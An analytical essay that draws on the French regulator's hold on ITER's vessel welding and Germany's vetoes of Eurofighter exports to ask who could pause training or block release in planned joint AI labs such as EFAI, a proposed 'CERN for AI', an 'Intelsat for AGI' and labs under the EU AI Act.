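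In 2014, ASN had allowed ITER to pour the concrete that supports the reactor, on condition that ITER show at this later stage that the equipment on top would not overload the concrete.

ITER applied for permission to start assembly on 1 February 2021, and ASN had a year to examine the file. On 25 January 2022, a week before the deadline, ASN president Bernard Doroszczuk wrote to the Director-General that the hold point would stay in place. His letter, *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022), is three pages long and specific.

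Doroszczuk wrote that the vessel's first two sectors were out of tolerance, so ITER could not be sure that its methods for making and inspecting the welds would work.

He also had objections about radiation. ITER expected the reactor to produce more neutrons over its lifetime than its design basis allowed. ITER's radiation maps did not show that it could control workers' exposure, partly because they did not properly account for materials becoming radioactive over time. The shielding design was unfinished. ITER had also reported large uncertainties about how much radioactive material an accident could release.

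The third concern was weight. The reactor building stands on a concrete slab 120 metres long and 80 metres wide, which rests on pads that protect it from earthquakes. ITER's calculations left out recent changes to the machine's weight, some combinations of extreme loads, and the fact that the slab had come away from some of its pads.

Radiation and weight are hard to settle separately because shielding is heavy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slab can carry another 2,000 tonnes but a corrected radiation map calls for 3,000 tonnes of extra concrete. ITER would have to redesign the shielding, close some rooms to staff or run the reactor less. All of these are easier before the vessel is welded into a single ring. ASN told ITER to explain how it would resolve any such conflict and how that would affect running the reactor.

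Doroszczuk urged ITER not to take any hard-to-reverse steps with the faulty sectors. He also recommended a thorough design review with outside experts before ITER applied again.

ITER's public response was calm. Perrier wrote in February 2022 that hold points were a normal part of nuclear construction and that the decision had not affected the assembly schedule so far. He expected to give ASN the key answers in the second quarter. In May, Bécoulet predicted that ASN would lift the hold by early autumn and that assembly would resume in November.

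Bécoulet also thought ITER had caused some of the trouble itself by being too scrupulous. ASN had wanted "envelopes and margins", meaning upper limits that would stay true while the design changed, but ITER had sent a detailed three-dimensional model whose details kept changing. He had a point, because a cautious upper limit is a better basis for approval than a precise forecast that is out of date within a month. But he also said ITER was considering changing "our level of communication and commitment". A regulator depends on the information it receives, and an organisation that gets more questions whenever it sends more detail will be tempted to send less. At the end of the year ASN stressed that ITER must provide information transparently, promptly and fully.

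The two sides also seem to have understood the scope of the hold differently. Doroszczuk wrote that assembly could not begin, while Perrier wrote only about welding. In May 2022 ITER lowered its first module into the pit, with one of the out-of-tolerance sectors inside. ASN mentioned this in its report on that year but did not call it a breach. In practice, the hold has stopped the welding but none of the work that comes before it.

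### Cracked pipes in the thermal shield

The magnets around the vessel work at −269 °C. Thermal shields, silver-plated panels with cooling pipes welded to them, fill the narrow gap between the hot vessel and the cold magnets. In November 2021, two months before ASN's letter, helium tests found leaks in a shield component that had been at ITER for a year and a half.

ITER's investigators traced the cracks in the pipes to the hydrochloric acid that the manufacturer used to clean the panels before plating them. Traces of chlorine stayed in tiny pockets beside the pipe welds and slowly attacked the metal, which bending and welding had already put under stress. The cracks were up to 2.2 millimetres deep and in some places went through the pipe wall. ITER came to see the problem as a design weakness, because the way the pipes were attached made it impossible to wash the residue away completely.

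The investigators first had to find out whether the fault affected a few panels or all of them. While they were still investigating, ITER lowered the first module into the pit. The hold point did not prevent this, and Doroszczuk's letter does not mention the shield. Nothing required ITER to wait for the answer, so installation continued.

Pietro Barabaschi, who became Director-General in 2022, said "the risk is too high" and "we must assume the problem is extensive." A leak during operation would be very serious, and the pipes were almost impossible to reach inside an assembled module. ITER announced at the end of 2022 that it would lift the module out and take it apart.

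Until then, ITER had been considering repairing the vessel sector inside the pit, where space was tight and metal particles might contaminate other equipment. Because the shield problem meant the module had to come out anyway, ITER dropped that option and could repair the sector properly outside the pit.

### The new schedule and the position in 2026

The repairs took about three years. A contractor in India removed around 11 kilometres of pipe and ground away a tonne of silver before fitting new pipes, and finished in July 2026. Other teams rebuilt the edges of the sectors, adding metal where the surface was too low and machining it down where it was too high. They handed over the last repaired sector on 2 September, according to the ITER Organization's *A summer of substantial progress* (2026). The sector that ITER had lowered into the pit in May 2022 returned to the pit in June 2025.

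ITER presented a new schedule in June 2024. It now aims to begin research operation in 2034, nine years after its earlier target for first plasma. Experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel that produces the most neutrons, move from 2035 to 2039, according to Nuclear News' *ITER begins operations at its magnet cold test facility*.

The plan also changed how ITER will argue that the reactor is safe. ASNR, which ASN became in 2025 after merging with its technical adviser, says ITER had found it difficult to demonstrate safety conclusively for the project's whole life. ITER now proposes to do this in stages, using what it learns in one phase to justify the next. This approach reflects how little anyone knows about a machine of this kind. ITER could therefore finish building the reactor, and run it for years, before showing that the most radioactive phase can go ahead.

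Work on the site is going well by ITER's recent standards. The sixth of nine modules went into the pit in July 2026, almost six months ahead of the new schedule (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026), and the seventh followed in late November. Europe delivered the last sector in October (*Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026), and workers moved it into the assembly hall on 3 December (ITER Organization, 2026). ITER expects to have every module in the pit by mid-2027 and to finish welding the sectors together by early 2029.

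ITER still needs permission for the weld. According to ASNR's review of 2025, ITER planned to apply in 2026, four years after Bécoulet expected the matter to be over.

In April 2026 ASNR granted a different request from ITER, to exempt the vessel from France's rules for nuclear pressure equipment. Those rules were written with fission reactors in mind, and ITER argued that magnetic forces put far more load on its vessel than the pressure of the cooling water does. As conditions of the exemption, ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2026) requires ITER to draw up a list of safety requirements for the vessel within a year, to pay for an outside body to check its manufacture, installation and repair, and to decide in advance how large a flaw it will tolerate in the welds between sectors.

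Barabaschi welcomed the ruling as "very important for the timely progress of the ITER project" in the ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026). The engineering argument looks sound, and ASNR did not change the hold point, though a sceptic could read the ruling as a regulator giving way to a schedule. ITER can appeal such a decision only to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, not to its own Council.

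ASNR is not yet satisfied with how ITER manages safety. In October 2024 ITER gave its operating teams more responsibility for safety. After five inspections in 2025, ASNR found that the new organisation was still incomplete and that the handling of deviations needed more work. It also thought ITER was not paying enough attention to the combined effect of its many design changes, which is close to what Doroszczuk wrote in 2022. ITER's own inspectors judged compliance satisfactory overall, although they too wanted better records and plans for supervising contractors.

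ASNR publishes the letters it sends after each inspection. Madia's assessment, which the members commissioned for themselves, reached the public through a leak.

### How much the regulator achieved

ASN stopped a weld that would have joined two misshapen sectors with cracked pipes around them. The dates make it less certain that this saved the project from a disaster, and ASN did not find every problem.

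| Problem | Who found it | What would probably have happened without ASN |
|---|---|---|
| Sector edges out of tolerance | ITER | ITER tries to weld them with adjusted tools |
| Cracked pipes in the thermal shield | ITER | ITER takes the module apart anyway, if it has not welded it first |
| Gaps in the radiation maps and load calculations | ASN and its technical advisers, working from ITER's file | ITER welds the vessel and deals with them later |

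Problems with the shield would have forced a long stop whatever ASN did. In February 2022 ITER was still months away from finishing a second module, so it had nothing to weld the first one to. Bécoulet hoped to resume assembly in November, and ITER announced at about that time that it would remove the first module. Without the hold, the welders might have finished before the investigators did, and workers would then have had to cut the vessel apart to reach the pipes. The hold removed that risk, although ASN had imposed it for other reasons.

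ASN probably pushed ITER towards repairing the steel in the sectors instead of adjusting its tools. ITER was planning to adjust the tools in February 2022 and was considering repairs later that year. In between, it had to answer ASN's doubts about whether the welds would work. But ITER's engineers might have turned to repairs because of their own measurements, and ITER has not explained why it changed its plan.

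The case for ASN's review is strongest on radiation and weight. A leaking pipe would not have exposed a gap in a radiation map. ITER had a strong interest in proceeding with the weld, and the seven governments, which had already waited years, had little reason to look for problems that would cause another delay. ASN had the right to ask, technical advisers who could understand the answer, and no construction schedule to protect. ASN, a French authority, stopped assembly even though France and the EU had more money in ITER than anyone else.

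The hold has caused little delay so far. The European Commission already expected a delay of at least 17 months, not counting the effect of ASN's letter, and Bécoulet estimated the delay from the pandemic at around 20 months. Repairs then lasted until September 2026, so ITER could not have welded much sooner even with permission.

That may change with the next application. ITER has hired Westinghouse to do the welding, and if ASNR takes a year to review the file, as ASN did in 2021, it will decide in 2027, when all nine modules should be standing in the pit. If it then refused because of the shape of a single sector, ITER might have to lift a module of more than 1,000 tonnes out from between its neighbours. ASNR would have the same legal power to refuse that ASN had in 2022, but a refusal would be far more expensive.

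## Eurofighter exports and the national veto on sales

The French regulator stopped ITER partway through assembly, whereas the governments behind the Eurofighter have argued about who may buy the finished aircraft. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain build this combat jet together. Germany blocked the sale of new Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia for more than five years, and to Turkey for a time. Among these projects, the Eurofighter is therefore the closest match to withholding a finished AI model.

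No technical safety question was at stake in either case. The jets worked, and Germany's objections concerned the buyers.

### A promise not to obstruct

Firms in each partner country make the same parts for every Eurofighter, whichever air force will fly it. German firms make the centre fuselage and parts of the cockpit section, and do some of the work on the engine. The original division of work was based on the number of aircraft each government planned to buy. According to FlightGlobal, Britain's share was based on a plan to buy 232, but by July 2009 it had ordered only 184, including 24 that were going to Saudi Arabia.

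A German firm needs a German export licence to send Eurofighter parts to a partner country, even if the finished jet will stay there, as the government told members of parliament in the Bundestag's *Lieferung von Eurofighter Kampfflugzeugen an Saudi-Arabien* (2006). If Germany refuses the licence, Britain cannot get the centre fuselage it needs to finish a jet for sale. The other partners can also block exports of their own parts, so each of the four can veto a deal, as AFP reported in Ahram Online's *Germany ready to sell Eurofighter jets to Saudi Arabia* (2024).

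In October 1986, however, the four governments agreed in writing not to obstruct one another's sales of the products they developed together. A country that refused to supply its parts would have to let the exporting partner set up another source, and pay for it if necessary. But when the MPs asked in 2006 whether Germany had assured its partners in writing that they could export without German approval, the government said no, so Germany still had the power to block exports despite agreeing not to use it.

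Outsiders cannot check the exact wording because the partners have never published the seven memoranda of understanding they signed between 1986 and 1997, according to the Bundestag's *Deutsche Rüstungsdeals mit Saudi-Arabien und anderen am Jemen- oder Libyenkrieg beteiligten Staaten* (2023). MPs asked whether these documents contain a veto, or require compensation from a country that breaks them. The German government described the memoranda but answered neither question. The partners did have an explicit power to stop sales while the jet was in development. A British defence minister told Parliament that they could require companies to refrain from a sale or attach conditions to it (Hansard, 1994).

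Lewis reported in the 1990s that the companies had also divided 18 possible buyers among themselves, with each firm leading in the countries where it had the strongest ties. The lead company negotiates the sale, but it still needs parts from all four countries.

### Saudi Arabia and the 48 jets

Saudi Arabia ordered 72 Eurofighters from Britain in 2007 and received the last of them in 2017. Warsight's *Saudi Arabia's F-35 option* (2026) attributes delays in the deal to a failed plan to build 48 of the aircraft in Saudi Arabia and a long argument about price. Germany did not cause these delays. In 2006 its government called the deal an important export success and left the political judgement mainly to Britain. The Bundestag's *Rüstungsexporte nach Saudi-Arabien 2015 und 2016* records that a decade later the government was still citing its obligations under the joint agreements when it licensed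 parts.

In 2018 Britain and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum of intent for 48 more Eurofighters. Germany's governing parties had resolved that year not to export arms to countries taking part in the war in Yemen, where Saudi Arabia led a coalition of Arab states. In July German MPs asked whether the 1986 promise left Germany free to run its own export policy, and the government replied that it decided each case individually (Bundestag's *Probleme mit Militär-Aufträgen* (2018)). In August the government instead emphasised that none of the partners prevents another's sales, and said Britain had told it about the 48 jets (Bundestag's *Deutsche Anteile am Eurofighter und dessen Einsatz im Jemenkrieg* (2018)).

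Two months later, Germany halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia after the killing of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, though the 1986 promise had not changed.

As exceptions to the halt, Berlin kept licensing parts for joint projects with allies, and in 2022 it approved about €38 million of exports for Saudi Arabia, including parts for Eurofighters and older Tornado jets. Those parts went mostly through Britain. Germany was therefore helping to maintain Saudi Arabia's existing jets while blocking the sale of 48 more. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping German weapons out of the war in Yemen, though it spared Berlin a worse quarrel with London.

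The British government and the manufacturer BAE Systems led the campaign for the new order, according to Breaking Defense (2024). In the Bundestag's *Eurofighter-Kauf Saudi-Arabiens bei Großbritannien*, MPs quote Sven Giegold, a state secretary in Germany's economy ministry, as speaking of "enormous pressure" from the partner countries. By refusing, Germany also lost work. Airbus's German defence business has a 29% share of the programme, so if the partners divided export orders in the same way, 48 jets would bring it the equivalent of about 14 aircraft.

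Chancellor Olaf Scholz at first resisted selling the jets to Saudi Arabia. On 12 July 2023 he said there would be no decision "any time soon", which officials suggested meant after the 2025 election, according to Shephard Media's *Germany to postpone decision on Eurofighter sale to Saudi Arabia*. The stated reason was the coalition's rule against arming countries involved in the Yemen war. But Berlin had reportedly approved A400M transport aircraft for the United Arab Emirates, which was also involved in that war. When MPs asked about the difference, the government declined to discuss cases that might still be open.

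Germany changed its policy less than six months after Scholz's remark. On 7 January 2024 the foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, said during a visit to Israel that Germany would not oppose the British plans. She said Saudi Arabia was helping to stop attacks on Israel by the Houthis, the armed movement the Saudis had been fighting in Yemen. Scholz's spokesperson said the chancellor agreed, and added that the Saudi air force had used Eurofighters to shoot down Houthi missiles. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, said that the human rights situation in Saudi Arabia "still doesn't meet our standards", according to The Aviationist's *Germany Drops Objection To Supplying Eurofighter Jets To Saudi Arabia* (2024). The government therefore stopped blocking the sale while it still held one of its original objections.

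Bloomberg's *Germany Signals It May Lift Veto on Eurofighter Sale to Saudi* reports that a co-leader of the Greens, the party of both Baerbock and Habeck, objected at once. Other observers doubted that the Houthi missiles fully explained the shift, and Shephard Media's *Sky high diplomacy* cites experts who noted that Saudi Arabia already had a capable fighter fleet. The government had approved 150 air-defence missiles for Saudi Arabia in late December, DW reported, so the shift had begun before Baerbock spoke. Years of British pressure may have made the shift easier but had not brought it about by July 2023.

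Lifting the block did not produce a sale. France was in talks to sell Saudi Arabia 54 Rafales, fighters it builds without the Eurofighter partners. In October 2025, almost 22 months after Baerbock's announcement, the UK government's *20,000 UK jobs secured as Türkiye buys 20 Typhoon jets* described the Turkish deal as the first new order for British Typhoons (Britain's name for the Eurofighter) since 2017, so Saudi Arabia had evidently still not signed. On 17 September 2026 the US State Department approved a $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35 stealth fighters to Saudi Arabia.

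The matching number does not show that the F-35s replaced the British order, and Saudi Arabia might have wanted a stealth aircraft anyway. But a seller can lose the deal even if the government lifts its block after five years, because the buyer has had time to look elsewhere.

### The Turkish order

Turkey spent several years trying to buy 40 Eurofighters, again with Britain as the seller. Germany's Federal Security Council, a committee of senior ministers that decides on sensitive arms exports, blocked the sale because of tensions between Turkey and Greece, according to Bloomberg Government's *UK, Turkey Sign Eurofighter Deal After Germany Gives Nod* (2025). Turkish Minute's *UK, Germany clear path for Turkey to acquire Eurofighter jets* (2025) also mentions political tensions between Germany and Turkey. Germany was blocking a sale to a NATO ally, partly out of concern for Greece, which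 is also a NATO member.

Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, replaced Scholz as chancellor in May 2025. On 23 July his spokesman, Stefan Kornelius, announced that Germany had sent Turkey written approval. A few hours earlier the British and Turkish defence ministers had signed a memorandum of understanding in Istanbul, according to TRT World's *Germany clears final hurdle for Eurofighter jet deal with Türkiye* (2025).

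Turkey ordered 20 jets on 27 October, half the number that Germany had approved. Britain said the sale would strengthen NATO's deterrence and secure 20,000 British jobs. The aircraft, their weapons and the integration work cost about £5.4 billion, according to ADS's *Twenty Typhoons bought by Türkiye* (2025). Janes reports that the two countries agreed a further £2.6 billion for training and support on 25 March 2026, with deliveries to begin in 2030. British firms will do 37% of the work on the jets (Army Recognition's *UK and Türkiye sign 8bn deal for 20 Eurofighter Typhoons*), and other countries, including Germany, will do the rest.

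The change of chancellor is the obvious explanation for Germany's approval. Merz's party had already called for the Saudi sale while in opposition, arguing that Saudi Arabia might otherwise move closer to China (Qantara's *Germany's opposition CDU backs sale of advanced jets to Saudi Arabia*). But European governments were also rearming against Russia by then, and Turkey has one of NATO's larger armies, so Scholz might eventually have agreed too.

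### Why the blocks lasted

The sale could not go ahead without German parts, so Germany could block it by doing nothing. It did not need a majority, and Scholz could hold up the sale without announcing a final refusal, simply by saying that there would be no decision soon.

A default that let Britain export the jets unless a majority of the partners objected would probably have reversed the outcome. Germany would have needed at least two of the other three partners to join it, which was unlikely. Britain wanted the order, and Giegold himself said that Germany's European partners were not willing to stop deliveries to Saudi Arabia over Yemen.

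Because Germany alone could block the Eurofighter sales, they could go ahead only if the German government changed its position. It dropped its objection to the Saudi sale when it saw an advantage for Israel's security, and to the Turkish sale under a new chancellor. No outside body reviewed either refusal or set a test that the buyer could pass. If one government's veto were all that kept an AI model from a dangerous buyer, that veto might last only until the government's foreign policy changed.

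Blocking a sale was also the exception. Between 2015 and 2017, Germany licensed Eurofighter exports involving Oman and Kuwait, which drew much less publicity than the Saudi and Turkish cases. Those two cases show how a veto works once a government decides to use it, but they are weak evidence of how often governments do.

### "German-free" weapons and a new treaty

Critics argue that such vetoes drive partners to design equipment without components from the country that uses them. In 2019 Anne-Marie Descôtes, then the French ambassador to Germany, wrote that Germany's export controls seemed unpredictable rather than strict, and followed its domestic politics. She said that more and more companies were choosing "German-free" strategies to avoid German components. The German government rejected the charge of unpredictability. In Defense News' *German leaders abandon blockade of Eurofighter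 sale to Saudi Arabia* (2024), the aerospace analyst Richard Aboulafia said that, without a change of policy, Germany's credibility as a partner in arms programmes was "very much in doubt".

The best evidence for this argument concerns the Meteor, a European air-to-air missile that Saudi Arabia had ordered for its Eurofighters. A German company, Bayern-Chemie, makes its motor, and in February 2019 a French newspaper reported that Germany had blocked the export. Janes raised the possibility of substitute components or cancelled orders, which shows that people in the industry took the idea seriously, but not that anyone replaced the motor. German MPs later asked whether worry about such blocks explained France's wish to run the FCAS fighter itself, and the government said it had no information to that effect.

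Since 1986, the Eurofighter agreement had given partners a way around a veto at the blocking country's expense. There is no public sign that Britain used it. A second source for centre fuselages would have needed new tooling and years of preparation, a lot for 48 aircraft, and demanding that Germany pay would have started another dispute. It is much easier to avoid depending on a partner when designing the next product than to remove that dependence from one already in production.

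Governments have responded more clearly by writing new rules. France, Germany and Spain signed a treaty on arms exports on 17 September 2021, and Britain joined on 5 December 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* does not list Italy as a party. Britain's foreign ministry published the text as *Agreement on defence export controls* (2025).

Under Article 1, a country in a joint government programme may oppose a partner's export only if the sale "compromises its direct interests or its national security". An objecting country must tell its partners within two months of learning about the proposed sale, and the countries must then hold high-level talks. The objecting country must also make every effort to suggest an alternative.

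Scholz would have broken this treaty by leaving the Saudi order undecided for years. Germany would have had to object within two months and explain how 48 jets for Saudi Arabia harmed its "direct interests", which is harder than pointing to Saudi conduct in Yemen. But the treaty does not define that term or give a court the power to rule on it. It also does not treat silence as consent, so if a government breaks the treaty by missing the deadline, the exporter still has no licence.

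The treaty goes further for parts outside joint programmes. If a country's parts make up no more than 20% of a weapon's value, it must license them without delay, with the same exceptions for direct interests and national security. The signatories excluded engines and complete airframes for combat aircraft from this rule.

Britain published guidance for exporters on 19 March 2026 (UK government, *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls*, 2026). Its policy paper on the treaty says partners should now look favourably on joint exports, but Britain will still assess every licence application under its own rules. Germany also still licenses its own parts.

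## Who could stop a model in the joint AI labs now planned

Governments planning a joint AI lab can decide who may stop a training run or a release before they have a model. The Eurofighter governments were still writing export rules 39 years after they first promised not to obstruct one another. Europe has launched one joint AI lab, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Researchers have proposed others, including "CERN for AI" and "Intelsat for AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

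### EFAI's first year

The original plan, announced in November 2025, came from France, Germany and the European Commission. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, reported that it was then called the European Frontier AI initiative and was due to launch in late March. It launched on 2 December, about eight months late.

MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* listed AI agents, robots and world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change) among the early research priorities. The Élysée now describes a non-profit lab, based on open science, that will look "beyond large language models" and take on projects too long-term for venture capital and too large for universities. Telecompaper describes it simply as a lab for frontier models. The difference matters for safety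 because a lab that tries new methods will have fewer existing tests for the results.

The Commission also has a Frontier AI Initiative, which is part of its Apply AI Strategy (OECD, *Frontier AI Initiative*, 2026). In early 2026 it invited experts to help shape that programme (European Commission, *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*). The names are confusingly similar, but rules written for one may not apply to the other.

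### Who pays for EFAI

Private partners have committed €800 million over five years. They include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. If the €800 million is part of the roughly €1 billion announced in initial funding, companies are providing up to four-fifths of that funding.

The states plan to contribute mainly in kind. At an assumed €2 per GPU-hour, their 100 million GPU-hours a year are worth €200 million, somewhat more than the private money. But the states have not yet fixed what each will provide, according to Paperjam's *IA*. Until they do, nobody can calculate a weighted vote or a return coefficient for EFAI. The talks over contributions are also the obvious time for a government to ask for something in return, such as a research site or a veto.

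A company that pays for research because it hopes to use the results has an interest in seeing the lab's models released. That is a reason to keep private funders out of release decisions, though governments that hope for new start-ups have a similar interest.

EFAI has an advisory committee, and Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, as a member. Advisers can warn a director about a model, but they can stop it only if the lab's rules give them that power.

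### What EFAI's legal form would settle

The governments intend to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body that three or more EU countries can create for a shared digital project. The Commission has promised to speed up the approval. In one EDIC, eight countries pool resources for digital services in education (European Commission, *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education*). Another is an alliance for language technologies (European Commission, *Progress report on multi-country projects*, 2025). Neither was set up to handle an experiment that someone might need to stop at short notice.

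The 2022 EU decision that created EDICs sets some of the voting rules. An assembly of members appoints a director and makes the main decisions, including those on the budget. Every EU country that contributes, in money or in kind, has a vote. Private organisations can join, but the countries must together hold a majority of the votes, however much the private members pay. The Commission attends without a vote, but it can veto decisions about activities funded by EU programmes that it manages centrally.

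The decision leaves the weight of each member's vote to the consortium's statutes. It is a general law about digital infrastructure and does not mention training runs or model releases. EFAI's members could therefore require anything from a simple majority to unanimity for a pause.

The guaranteed majority for states protects them less than it seems to. Suppose the seven states have one vote each and private members have six votes between them, the most that the rule would allow. If the private members all want training to continue, they need only one state to join them:

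6 private votes + 1 state = 7 of 13 votes

One government and the companies would then outvote six governments under simple-majority voting. The statutes could prevent this by requiring a majority of the states as well as a majority of all votes, or by barring companies from voting on safety.

The assembly's power to stop a model also depends heavily on whether the EDIC runs the lab or only supplies computing time to a separate non-profit. If the EDIC runs the lab, the assembly could order the director to stop a run. If it only supplies computing time, the assembly might have no say over the research and could only cut off the lab's access to the computers. That is a crude way to pause a model, and it gives the assembly no control over copies of the weights the lab has already saved.

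Whatever the statutes contain, a state may also be able to stop a training run on its own territory by putting pressure on the supercomputer's operator. Because a run is hard to spread across distant machines, the state hosting it could have the most power in a safety dispute, even if it was chosen only because its computer was available.

If nobody decides whether to stop training, it will probably continue. A director with an approved budget and a block of computing time needs no further permission to use them, unless the statutes require training to pause for approval at set points. It is harder to predict whether a finished model would be released by default. In a lab committed to open science, researchers may expect to publish it, in which case withholding it would require a vote.

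Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) argues that Europe now makes many of its most important AI decisions through funding and public–private partnerships, which are harder to scrutinise than legislation. EFAI fits that description fairly well. Officials and company lawyers may decide who can halt a dangerous training run when they write a consortium's statutes, although seven parliaments could debate the question if it were set out in a law.

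### CERN for AI and the case against consensus

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a European lab to build AI that people can trust. Its paper, *Building CERN for AI*, borrows a phrase used by Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, but the lab's design is based less on CERN than the name suggests. CERN is a treaty organisation in which each member state has one vote. CFG starts instead from Mario Draghi's suggestion that Europe copy ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA.

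DARPA hires programme managers for a few years at a time and gives them unusual freedom to choose and end projects. In a lab built this way, the manager in charge of a training run would probably be best placed to stop it, because they would understand the test results and could act the same day. But a manager with three or four years to produce a breakthrough has a strong reason to interpret ambiguous results favourably, so a second person should also have the power to stop the run.

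CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* recommends boards and committees with both technical and political members, and "moving away from consensus-based models". It cites earlier European projects as warnings. ELDO's long indecision over the Europa rocket supports this advice.

Still, the advice is about agility, and dropping consensus speeds up every decision, including releasing a model over one member's objection. A lab could instead let a small group halt a training run without consulting anyone, but require broad agreement before releasing the weights.

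CFG also offers the founding of the UK AI Safety Institute as a partial template, citing its strong purpose, political backing and agile structure. The institute started quickly, but it belonged to a single government, so its leaders did not have to persuade six others.

### How Intelsat divided its votes

Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, began in 1964 under temporary agreements that gave the United States 61% of the votes. On important matters, a proposal needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, or 73.5% in total. The United States therefore needed the support of members holding at least 12.5% of the votes, and the other members, with 39% between them, could not pass such a proposal without the United States.

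A permanent agreement took effect in 1973. Each member's investment followed its use of the satellites, and its votes followed its investment, with a ceiling of 40% for any one governor on the board. An important decision could pass in either of two ways:

- governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it, provided there were at least four of them
- all the governors except three supported it, whatever their votes added up to

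Suppose the United States had held 40% of the vote on a board of 25 governors. The other 24 would have held 60%, too little to pass a decision by the first route, but 22 of them could have passed it by the second. The United States, though by far the strongest member, would have needed three allies to block the decision, so it had no outright veto.

Intelsat awarded contracts by open international tender for the best combination of quality, price and delivery time, with no work-share quota. American companies built most of the early satellites. European governments resented this, and it was one of their reasons for wanting their own space industry.

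The United States also had power that did not depend on the board. France and Germany built a communications satellite, Symphonie, but had no rocket to launch it after Europa failed. The United States launched it in December 1974 on condition that they not use it commercially in competition with Intelsat. The episode helped persuade France that Europe needed Ariane. A country that makes the most advanced AI chips could impose a similar condition on a joint lab without casting a vote.

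### What changes in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought, a research group, has proposed an AGI project led by the United States and modelled on Intelsat, and has drafted treaty text for it. Members would vote in proportion to their equity, and the United States would hold 52%, enough to win any simple-majority vote alone. It would need other members' votes only for a few major decisions, such as what values to train into the model and when to deploy it, which would require a two-thirds majority.

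If the other members hold the remaining 48%, the arithmetic for a deployment is:

66.7% needed − 52% held by the United States = 14.7% needed from others

With 52% of the votes, the United States would need a little less than a third of the other members' votes to approve a deployment. To block one that it wanted, the other members would need more than a third of all the votes, or about 70% of their own. They could not pass anything against the United States, since their 48% falls short of both majorities. The 1973 Intelsat agreement let nearly all the smaller members together outvote the largest one, but they could not outvote a member with 52% unless the treaty included a separate route like Intelsat's second one.

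Under this plan, the other members would have real influence over release but almost none over training. If a test went badly halfway through a run, the United States could order a pause on its own, or refuse one that every other member wanted. The others would have more say over training if the treaty counted starting each large run as a major decision, because it would then require a two-thirds vote.

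| | EFAI, if its EDIC runs the lab | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | States, largely in computing time, and private partners | Members, by buying equity |
| Who votes? | Contributing states, which must together outvote any private members | Members in proportion to equity, with 52% for the United States |
| Who can stop training? | The director or assembly, depending on the statutes, and in practice whoever operates the computers | The United States, unless a pause counts as a major decision |
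| Who approves release? | The statutes would have to name someone | Members with two-thirds of the votes |
| What if nobody decides? | Training probably continues, and release depends on the statutes | Training probably continues, and the model stays undeployed |

Who could stop a model would depend a good deal on the definition of deployment. A lab can use a model to write code, run experiments and design the next model without offering it to any customer. If deployment means only public release, the United States could approve all of this internal use alone.

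The case for giving one country so much power is that it might not join otherwise. The United States has most of the leading developers and could go ahead without partners. For a smaller country, 2% of the votes in such a project may be better than no seat. That is a persuasive reason to join, but it doesn't make the smaller country's vote more useful in an emergency.

Copying Intelsat's link between use and votes would also be risky. Countries that used more satellite capacity paid more and got more votes, which was fair. In an AI lab, the same rule would give the most votes to the countries that used its models most, and they would usually be the most eager for the next release.

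### Does the AI Act create a hold point?

For a lab in the EU, the European Commission is the closest equivalent to the French regulator that held up ITER's assembly. The Commission enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.

The Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its computers against attack.

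EFAI could reach that threshold easily. Suppose each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a reasonable figure for a chip of the Nvidia H100 generation. The number of GPU hours needed is:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 7 million

Reaching the threshold would take 7% of EFAI's planned computing time for one year. If all of its roughly 11,400 GPUs could work on the same run, that would take about 25 days. If the seven states each supplied an equal share of the computing time, any one state's share would be enough to reach the threshold in six months.

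A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training begins. But it doesn't need permission to continue or to release the model, so work goes ahead unless the Commission notices a problem, builds a case and acts. At ITER the default was the opposite, because the French regulator could keep the vessel from being welded by leaving a hold point in place.

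The Commission has fairly strong powers once it acts. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts and examine a model directly, including its source code. If its evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or distribution, or order the developer to withdraw it. Under the Act's timetable, its enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026, so it has very little experience using them.

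An order to withdraw a model achieves little once the lab has published the weights. EFAI could face this problem because it is committed to open science. The Act exempts some open-source models from paperwork, but not those that pose systemic risk.

Fines would do little to discipline a publicly funded lab. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If EFAI had an income of €200 million, all counted as turnover, 3% would be €6 million, so the maximum would be €15 million. The lab would pay the fine with money from its founding governments and companies, and a missed release might cost them more.

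The Commission is also a less detached regulator than the French one was. It helped launch EFAI, is speeding up the EDIC's approval, and would sit in the assembly. The AI Office, which enforces the rules on models, is part of the department that promotes European AI and its computing infrastructure. A Commission official who refused to let EFAI release its first model would disappoint colleagues in the same department, though none of this proves that the office would be lenient.

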